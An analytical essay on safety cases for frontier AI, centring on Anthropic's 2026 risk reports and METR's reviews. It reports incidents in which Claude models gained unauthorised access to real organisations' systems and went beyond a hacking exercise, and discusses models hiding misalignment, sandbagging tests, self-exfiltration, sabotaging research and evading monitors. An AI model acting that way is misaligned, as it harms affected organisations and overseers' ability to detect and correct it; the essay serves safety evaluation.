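Separate lines of argument can raise confidence in a safety case, but a shared assumption limits how much. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't cause serious harm, and also that its safeguards would prevent such harm even if it could. Either argument would be sufficient, and the developer is 90% confident in each. If they are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both fail, so the combined confidence is 99%. But both may assume that the model didn't hold back during testing. If there is a 5% chance that this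 assumption is false, and both arguments then fail, the combined confidence is only about 95%. Adding more arguments that depend on the same assumption can't raise it above 95%.

| Structure of the argument | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Five independent premises, all needed, at 95% each | 77% |
| A hundred independent premises, all needed, at 99% each | 37% |
| Two independent lines of argument at 90% each | 99% |
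| Two lines at 90% each, with a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false | 95% |
| Two lines at 90% each, which always fail together | 90% |

The same reasoning applies to individual pieces of evidence. Let C be the claim, E₁ the evidence the developer already has, and E₂ a new result. Barrett and colleagues use the formula

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

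The left side is the factor by which the new result raises confidence in the claim. It is large when the result would be unlikely given the old evidence alone but likely if the claim is also true.

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model is harmless and runs another test, which a harmless model would pass 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, because the new test misses the same problems as earlier tests, a pass raises confidence only to 90.5%. If a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 98.8%. Repeating similar tests therefore adds much less confidence than looking for a different kind of evidence.

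### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 to make safety cases more rigorous. The developer first builds a positive case for safety, then searches for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong), and finally decides whether the doubts that remain are acceptable.

In the positive case, each step from one set of claims to another must be logically valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Evidence can't make a claim certain, so the developer chooses a threshold and treats the claim as true once the evidence is strong enough to meet it. High confidence in a claim doesn't show that the evidence is strong, because the assessor may have mostly believed the claim already. A test that raises confidence from 94% to 95% is much weaker evidence than one that raises it from 50% to 95%. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance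 Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that developers can save the argument behind a common kind of step as a reusable template, or "theory".

In the search for defeaters, the developer's team makes the strongest argument it can, and challengers look for flaws in it. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with sessions inside the team, then bringing in colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally outsiders. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system vulnerable to accidental launch. If nobody can resolve a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The developer must then assess the remaining risk and explicitly accept it before going ahead.

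The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) bases confidence on the number and severity of the defeaters the developer has dealt with. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, which is to count them and report, for example, that the developer has resolved 8 out of 10. But this doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a developer could improve the score by listing trivial objections. It is also unclear whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it.

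### What was hard to quantify

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Developers can't test a model for new kinds of attack that they can't yet describe, so the template relies on monitoring after release to address them. In a hypothetical example, the developer claims it could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, before the damage exceeded $1 billion.

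The seven-day claim depends on fast detection, a prompt revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown procedure that works. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in these, respectively. The product is only 43%, before allowing for doubts about the side-claims. One side-claim is that the developer's test of the shutdown procedure was realistic. An obvious defeater is that staff may not follow the procedure under pressure.

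Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to reach 95% confidence in a fragment of a safety case. A complete case would have many more components. If it had 100, each would need about 99.95% confidence. They doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence, particularly in claims about future events, though separate lines of argument might make the task easier.

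The doubt about detection also led Barrett and colleagues to a circular problem. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can describe the new attacks in advance. If the monitoring might be too slow, Assurance 2.0 requires assessing the remaining risk, which means estimating the likelihood and damage of the same unknown attacks. The researchers suggest placing more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. This may help with a cyberattack, but it is much less reassuring when the harm is irreversible.

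Bloomfield and Rushby attach little importance to the absolute numbers their method produces. They recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most. Many practitioners are more sceptical. In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

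### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that escaped during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, strongly criticised it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard most relevant to the accident. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

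These failures stemmed from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people responsible therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. An AI company that has released several models without a disaster could easily do the same.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) extended the criticism to military safety cases in general and called them self-fulfilling prophecies. The people who wrote these cases argued that the equipment was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. They were often outside consultants, who sometimes had not seen the aircraft. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave, who had seen GSN charts yards long, also warned that diagrams can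 give false comfort.

The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would focus on managing risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, and British authorities have kept them. The Military Aviation Authority's safety case manual, *MASSC*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. ONR includes the review's criticisms in its guidance for nuclear inspectors.

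### Cases written after development

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most proposals for AI concentrate on the decision to deploy. The developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, the argument also covers engineers' decisions throughout development.

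A safety case can change a system's design only if the developer starts writing it early enough. A developer who starts three weeks before release can add a filter or postpone the launch, but can't easily change what the model learned. Feakins and colleagues propose that the developer identify hazards before training and record how it reduced each one. To reduce the risk from weapons, for example, it might change the training data, then the later stages of training, and then the safeguards.

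An early safety case for an AI model would be less complete than one for an aircraft, because developers can't fully predict which abilities training will produce. But developers could still state in it which test results would prevent a release. If they commit to this before seeing the results, they will find it harder to explain away bad ones.

Feakins and colleagues also object that researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries. That record provides little support if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

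### Risk reports as an alternative

Ryan Greenblatt makes a more fundamental objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to produce serious safety cases that hold up for the most important risks, and thinks that trying to write one harms researchers' reasoning because their task becomes arguing that the model is safe. Greenblatt thinks this effect is worse if the company would release the model anyway, because the only consequence of a poor safety case would then be embarrassment.

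Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that gathers the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. The report wouldn't have to conclude how high the risk is. Outside experts without financial ties to the company would review the report and anything the company removed before publication.

Greenblatt acknowledges that under this proposal a company can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it. The public may then conclude from the risk report that the release should go ahead, whereas if a safety case were expected, the lack of a convincing one would count against the release. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to show their models are safe, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and nobody would stop them. A developer could also include a safety case in the risk report for others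 to criticise.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing poor practice, because a good safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod case shows that one-sided reasoning is a real danger, but not that a risk report would avoid it. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay doubted that a different name would make authors write more about extreme dangers. If the same employees write the document under the same commercial pressure, its name probably matters less than whether someone independent has the time and access to look for flaws in it.

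### False reassurance and the evidence for the method

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers designed them for mature technology, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out risks its writers don't know about, so decision-makers who rely on it may feel safer than they should. A long, well-organised document could make this worse if readers take its thorough treatment of known dangers as evidence about unknown ones.

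Defenders of the method accept much of this criticism. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that adequate safety cases are difficult to write and review, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work. But they think writing the argument down helps developers and outsiders find gaps in a risk assessment. It also lets developers choose the methods that suit a particular system.

Habli and colleagues at the University of York add that the main benefit of safety cases is the habit of examining safety openly throughout a system's life, and that without this habit the method can turn into bureaucracy. They want AI developers to connect arguments about a model to arguments about the whole system in which people will use it. For example, an AI system might recommend drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may identify a dangerous recommendation, such as a drug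 to raise blood pressure when the patient's is already high. Engineers can then train the model to avoid it, and the safety case should show how that training relates to the danger the doctors identified.

The York group also concedes that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that safety cases are used ineffectively much more often than well. It still treats the Nimrod accident as support for the method, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is good evidence that a careful case can find a fatal hazard, but not that organisations under pressure will usually write careful ones.

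The argument for using safety cases in AI therefore depends mostly on how they compare with the alternatives. A developer that doesn't write one still has to decide whether its evidence is sufficient, but outsiders have much less opportunity to find mistakes in that decision. This is a good reason to require safety cases, though it does little to justify trusting a model more because its developer has written one.

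### Whether a safety case is a standard of evidence

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe a safety case as a method of presenting safety evidence. On this description, a safety case is not a standard of evidence in the way a proof or a statistical bound is. A rule that only requires a safety case sets no limit on risk and no minimum confidence, so a developer could satisfy it with a detailed argument for a weak claim.

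A safety case becomes a standard when someone also sets the objective and the required confidence, and gives a reviewer the power to reject the case. In the biological example, a regulator could require at least 95% confidence that the model gives novices no material help. The developer's five premises at 95% each would then be insufficient, so the developer would need stronger evidence for them or another independent line of argument.

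A safety case adds to the individual pieces of evidence by requiring the developer to state the assumptions that connect them to the deployment decision. A developer with 10,000 clean test runs would have to claim explicitly that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't identify the situation as a test. A reviewer who finds either claim unconvincing can reject the case without disputing the test results.

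## A safety argument in practice: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has argued in a series of public reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these arguments. Each report works much like a safety case. The reports and reviews show how much assurance one leading developer has offered and how much of it an informed outsider accepted.

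### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began with a trial run, in case its safety policy later required such reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) examined the models in use in summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its review, METR sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed employees. Its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about whether some training methods made a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

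Two reports followed in February 2026. One covered the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. The other, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), had a wider scope, but Anthropic still rated the misalignment risk "very low". In April, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would need to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low.

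In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Readers can't tell from the labels alone whether the estimate rose by 10% or tenfold.

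### How the August argument divides the risk

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument, the most formal of the three, concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall and that Anthropic's staff already used heavily.

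Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, or sabotage a particular piece of it. It could plant weaknesses in code or alter training data to help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It could undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

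The quantity Anthropic wants to show is low is the expected catastrophic harm. It has three parts:

total harm = covered pathways + uncovered pathways + engineered misalignment.

The first two parts concern misalignment that arises by accident in training, and differ in whether the harm comes through one of the eight pathways. Engineered misalignment is the kind that a person or another AI system builds into a model deliberately. Anthropic then divides the harm from covered pathways by the kind of misalignment that causes it:

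covered pathways = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent.

Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular ones. The expected harm from each kind is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nobody intervened and by the chance that nobody intervenes in time.

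| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody intervenes | Chance that nobody intervenes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | Combined with the chance that it exists | Low (Claim 5) |

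The risk is a product of probabilities, so it is small if any one of them is small enough. Anthropic can therefore admit that known misalignment certainly exists and still argue that it adds little risk. Suppose known misalignment has a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and a 10% chance that nobody does. It then contributes a risk of 0.01%. Suppose unknown pervasive misalignment has only a 1% chance of existing, but would lead to catastrophe half the time and escape intervention 40% of the time. It then contributes 0.2%, twenty times as much. These invented figures illustrate why the argument depends so heavily on Claim 3.

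### The eight claims

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit harm.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Anthropic would be likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
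6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient, so uncovered pathways add little risk.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Claim 1 includes no rating for any of the factors, but Claims 2 to 5 all depend on it. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment in these models, but that is good evidence of safety only if the models couldn't have hidden such misalignment.

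For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to complete their tasks, and says it has found no evidence of covert misalignment. A model with strong covert capabilities might have left no such evidence.

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. Its earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. Training is unlikely to have produced misalignment that appeared only after deployment. Its own alignment assessment, which examines each model for misaligned behaviour, found none. Anthropic judges that each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the reasons this way is reasonable if they have different weaknesses, but a model that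 could hide misalignment would weaken at least three of them.

The reasons for Claim 4 are similar but weaker, because misbehaviour that occurs only in rare situations is harder to find. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

Claim 5 depends on monitoring. Some of Anthropic's monitoring reviews activity afterwards, and other measures block actions before they take effect. The argument about reversible harms has four steps: a model would probably need several attempts, many of them would happen where monitors operate, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then act in time. If each attempt had a 30% chance of detection, independently of the others, Anthropic would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. But if the model could tell which activity the monitors would miss, it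 might be no more likely to be caught in ten attempts than in one. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself elsewhere, where one success could be enough.

The other claims depend less on Claim 1. Anthropic treats unknown pervasive misalignment as the worst case, and in Claim 6 it is only moderately confident that it could prevent the harm. Claim 7 depends on whether Anthropic's staff thought of every important pathway. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that building hidden misalignment into a model is difficult and that few people would have a motive to do it.

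### If Claim 1 is only 90% likely

Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true, and the claims that rely on it lose their support if it is false. Then nobody can be more than 90% confident that the argument works, however good the rest of the evidence is. The other 10% isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because a model that can evade oversight may not be misaligned.

The doubt still limits what Anthropic can learn from finding nothing. Suppose that, before any checks, a model has a 10% chance of severe misalignment. If it can't hide the misalignment, the checks find it 95% of the time, and if it can, they never find it. The checks find nothing. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the model is misaligned anyway:

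| Confidence in Claim 1 | Chance of misalignment after finding nothing | The same, if the checks never miss misalignment that a model can't hide |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

Being 90% confident in Claim 1 instead of certain nearly triples the remaining chance of misalignment, and more checks of the same kind can't bring that chance below 1.1%. The calculation also assumes that misaligned models are no better than others at hiding. If they are better, the remaining chance is higher.

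Once Claim 1 is in doubt, the conclusion that the risk is low depends much more on the models' limited ability to cause a catastrophe, since a misaligned model would still have to succeed at one of the pathways. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, but this adds little reassurance about whether Claude can conceal something.

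### Incidents that the searches missed

A search can also miss misbehaviour that no model tried to hide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The scan led the company to disclose three incidents in July in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

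In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not known of the incident when it published its February reports, including the one about that model. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This wider search found no other incident of similar or greater severity, but the review relied on a model from the family under investigation.

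The August report had a more visible gap. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise, deliberately giving it internet access and turning off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic published its risk report ten days later and acknowledged that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. It had therefore rated the harm from known misalignment as low before examining one of the most serious known examples. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident in late October.

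### What METR accepted

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026, and its access varied. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it saw the unredacted text and other material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. But METR was concerned that the alignment assessment might not have been sensitive enough to detect misalignment, especially if the model recognised the tests. It also pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

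In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that none of its models was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR criticised. Even if a random sample of 16 had all given the same answer, it would still be possible, at 95% confidence, that 17% of the staff disagreed. METR also objected to the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

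METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Some of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

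The October review covered the August misalignment argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

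METR had good reason to put more weight on limited capability. The evidence for alignment training consists largely of not finding misalignment, so it depends on Claim 1. The evidence for safeguards depends on how well the monitoring works. Limited capability has more independent support, because outsiders can test the models themselves and millions of users would probably notice a dramatic new ability. A model could perform badly on purpose in tests, but doing so everywhere without anyone noticing would be harder. However, limited capability will stop being a reason for confidence as models improve.

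METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. An early warning is useful only if people notice it in time, so for the next model this disagreement may matter more than the agreement that current risk is low.

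Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. It could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

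### The standard in practice

In May and October, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it. The reports therefore met a standard of roughly "an informed reviewer's best guess is that the risk is low". If release had required 95% confidence in the conclusion, Anthropic would have needed better evidence than METR found in either report.

The reviews also came after the models were in use. METR published its verdict on the misalignment argument 97 days after the date the August report covered, and by then Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic separately reviews models before using them internally, but METR's public reviews could lead to changes only after that use had begun.

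An unfavourable review doesn't automatically stop a deployment either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when a rule written years earlier turns out to be badly designed, but without the commitment, Anthropic can agree with METR that its evidence is inadequate and keep using the model.

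### Cotra's case for evidence before verification

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to expect outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, though much of the debate assumes that this is their job. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague and general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them.

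Anthropic's August claims are more structured than most, but they are hard to verify for the reason Cotra gives. If a reviewer finds that one model hid its reasoning once, it is unclear whether this refutes the claim that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely". Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so readers can reach their own conclusions.

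Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's methods to copy and test them, which is difficult now because competitors rarely share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, because evaluators who publish the evidence can't easily hide a careless or overly friendly review.

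In the October review, METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public couldn't see, so a careful reader of the public report would probably have been too optimistic. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in July, Cotra (2026) describes other problems with secrecy, drawing on an earlier METR study of several AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by explaining how it related to misalignment, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff looked over the answers. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. When others saw it, they raised considerations that the group had missed.

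The main argument against publishing everything is that some evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable. A detailed account of what a monitor misses, for example, would help anyone trying to evade the monitor. Anthropic gives both reasons for its redactions. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR itself published the methodology of a later investigation but not its prompts or code.

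It is less clear that evidence has to come before verification. Trying to verify a claim can reveal what evidence is missing. When METR tried to check the February claim about automated research, it found that the survey was too small and suggested better questions. A company that published data without making a claim would also be harder to prove wrong. Cotra's argument is strongest against treating an evaluator's approval as sufficient when outsiders can't examine the reasons for it.

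### What can be said for Anthropic's approach

Anthropic explained its reasoning in enough detail for others to identify Claim 1 as the weak point. It raised its risk rating when it could have defended the lower one, and it let METR publish a review that called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public reports after the reviews in March and May, so the criticism had some practical effect.

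The company has also disclosed facts that damage its reputation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic volunteered a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

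Mowshowitz's favourable view assumes that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst facts. Admitting some failures makes this more believable, but a company could admit moderate failures and withhold the most serious ones. The terms of the November review reduce this problem, because METR could tell readers when an important conclusion depended on something they weren't allowed to see.

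## How each standard copes with unknown unknowns

Proofs, tests and expert judgement can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. In its August risk report, Anthropic explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Most other safety arguments depend on the same assumption but leave it unstated.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A developer can be ignorant of a danger in three ways:

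1. The hazard is on the list, but nobody knows how often it will cause harm. For example, a developer may know that its model sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug without having measured how often.
2. The hazard is not on the list, because nobody thought of it.
3. The safety argument contains an error. The hazard may be on the list with a low estimated risk, but the estimate rests on a false assumption or a mistake in the arithmetic.

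Testing works well for estimating an unknown rate. It is much less reliable for finding an unlisted hazard, because testers mostly design tests for the hazards they have listed. It may not reveal an error in the argument, because people can draw a wrong conclusion from correct test results.

### Errors in the argument

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, its overall probability is

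P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

In their example, the argument looks solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, at 1 in 1,000. The total is then

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times the risk in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. The worst-case formula x + y − xy is the special case in which a flaw makes the catastrophe certain.

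Strengthening the original safety claim barely changes the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the argument for that figure were as doubtful as the original one, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

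The total depends much more on the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, which is the hardest figure to estimate. If that probability is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total rises to 1 in 10,000. If it is 1 in a million, the total falls to 2 in a billion.

Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed, starting with retractions of biomedical papers. About 1 in 16,000 papers had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common. Hospitals made dosing errors in 1–2% of drug administrations, even though such errors can kill patients. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding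 or copying.

None of these figures directly measures the error rate of safety calculations, but Ord and colleagues also describe a flawed safety calculation. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating in the United States, physicists examined whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give about a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake, which is over a million times the limit they had put on the annual risk.

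The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space. Nobody could observe an Earth that had been destroyed, so its survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was safe enough, but nobody could have known this before checking.

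One objection is that a flaw could also mean the real risk is lower than the estimate. That is true, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the real risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. That reply is of little use to an AI developer that has described in its threat model how its system could cause a catastrophe.

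### Estimating what is missing from the list

An assessor can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a list of failures by looking at the rare entries. Alan Turing devised the method during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not seen before is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of failures observed.

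Suppose a developer has logged 200 failures of an AI agent and sorted them into 14 kinds, six of which occurred only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore about 6/200, or 3%.

This is because a failure picked at random from the 200 has a 3% chance of being one of the six that are the only examples of their kind, and so of being new to anyone who had seen only the other 199. If the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a day, about 30 of the next day's 1,000 failures will be of kinds missing from the log.

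Red-teamers could use the estimate to decide when to stop. If 20 of their 40 successful attacks are each the only one of their kind, the next successful attack has about an even chance of being of a new kind, so it is too early to stop. But the estimate applies only to what the same team would find by the same methods. A different team might find new kinds of attack much faster.

The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Suppose the agent has an undetected fault that would cause a catastrophe once in 10 million tasks. That fault would account for a tiny part of the 3%, so the log would look almost the same with or without it.

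The estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same. If the developer gives the agent access to a new tool, nobody can estimate from the old log how many new kinds of failure the tool will introduce. The estimate depends on how finely people sort the failures. If every failure counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%, and if they all count as "wrong output", it is zero. Finally, the log contains only failures that someone noticed.

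### The five standards compared

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, observes that an error in a specification can undermine both proof and testing, because tests based on the specification leave out the same real-world features that the specification does. The same problem can affect all five standards. If a developer uses one threat model to choose its proofs, tests, red-team scenarios and questions for experts, a danger missing from that threat model is likely to be missing from all of them.

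| Standard | What has to be complete | Possible sign that a danger is missing | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The specification and the world model | Events that the world model rules out, if someone is monitoring for them | The proof is valid, but harm comes from outside the model |
| Statistical bound | The range of situations in the sample, and the kinds of failure that the judge can recognise | New kinds of failure in the log | The bound is correct for the sample but too low for real use |
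| Red-team failure rate | The attackers' ideas, skills and scenarios | New kinds of success late in the exercise | The team finds nothing because it searched in the wrong places |
| Structured expert judgement | The scenarios that the panel considers | Experts who disagree about what could happen, or who propose new scenarios | The panel agrees on a low risk because it shares a blind spot |
| Safety case | The list of hazards and the search for defeaters | A premise without evidence, or a defeater that nobody can resolve | A thorough argument about known hazards hides a missing one |

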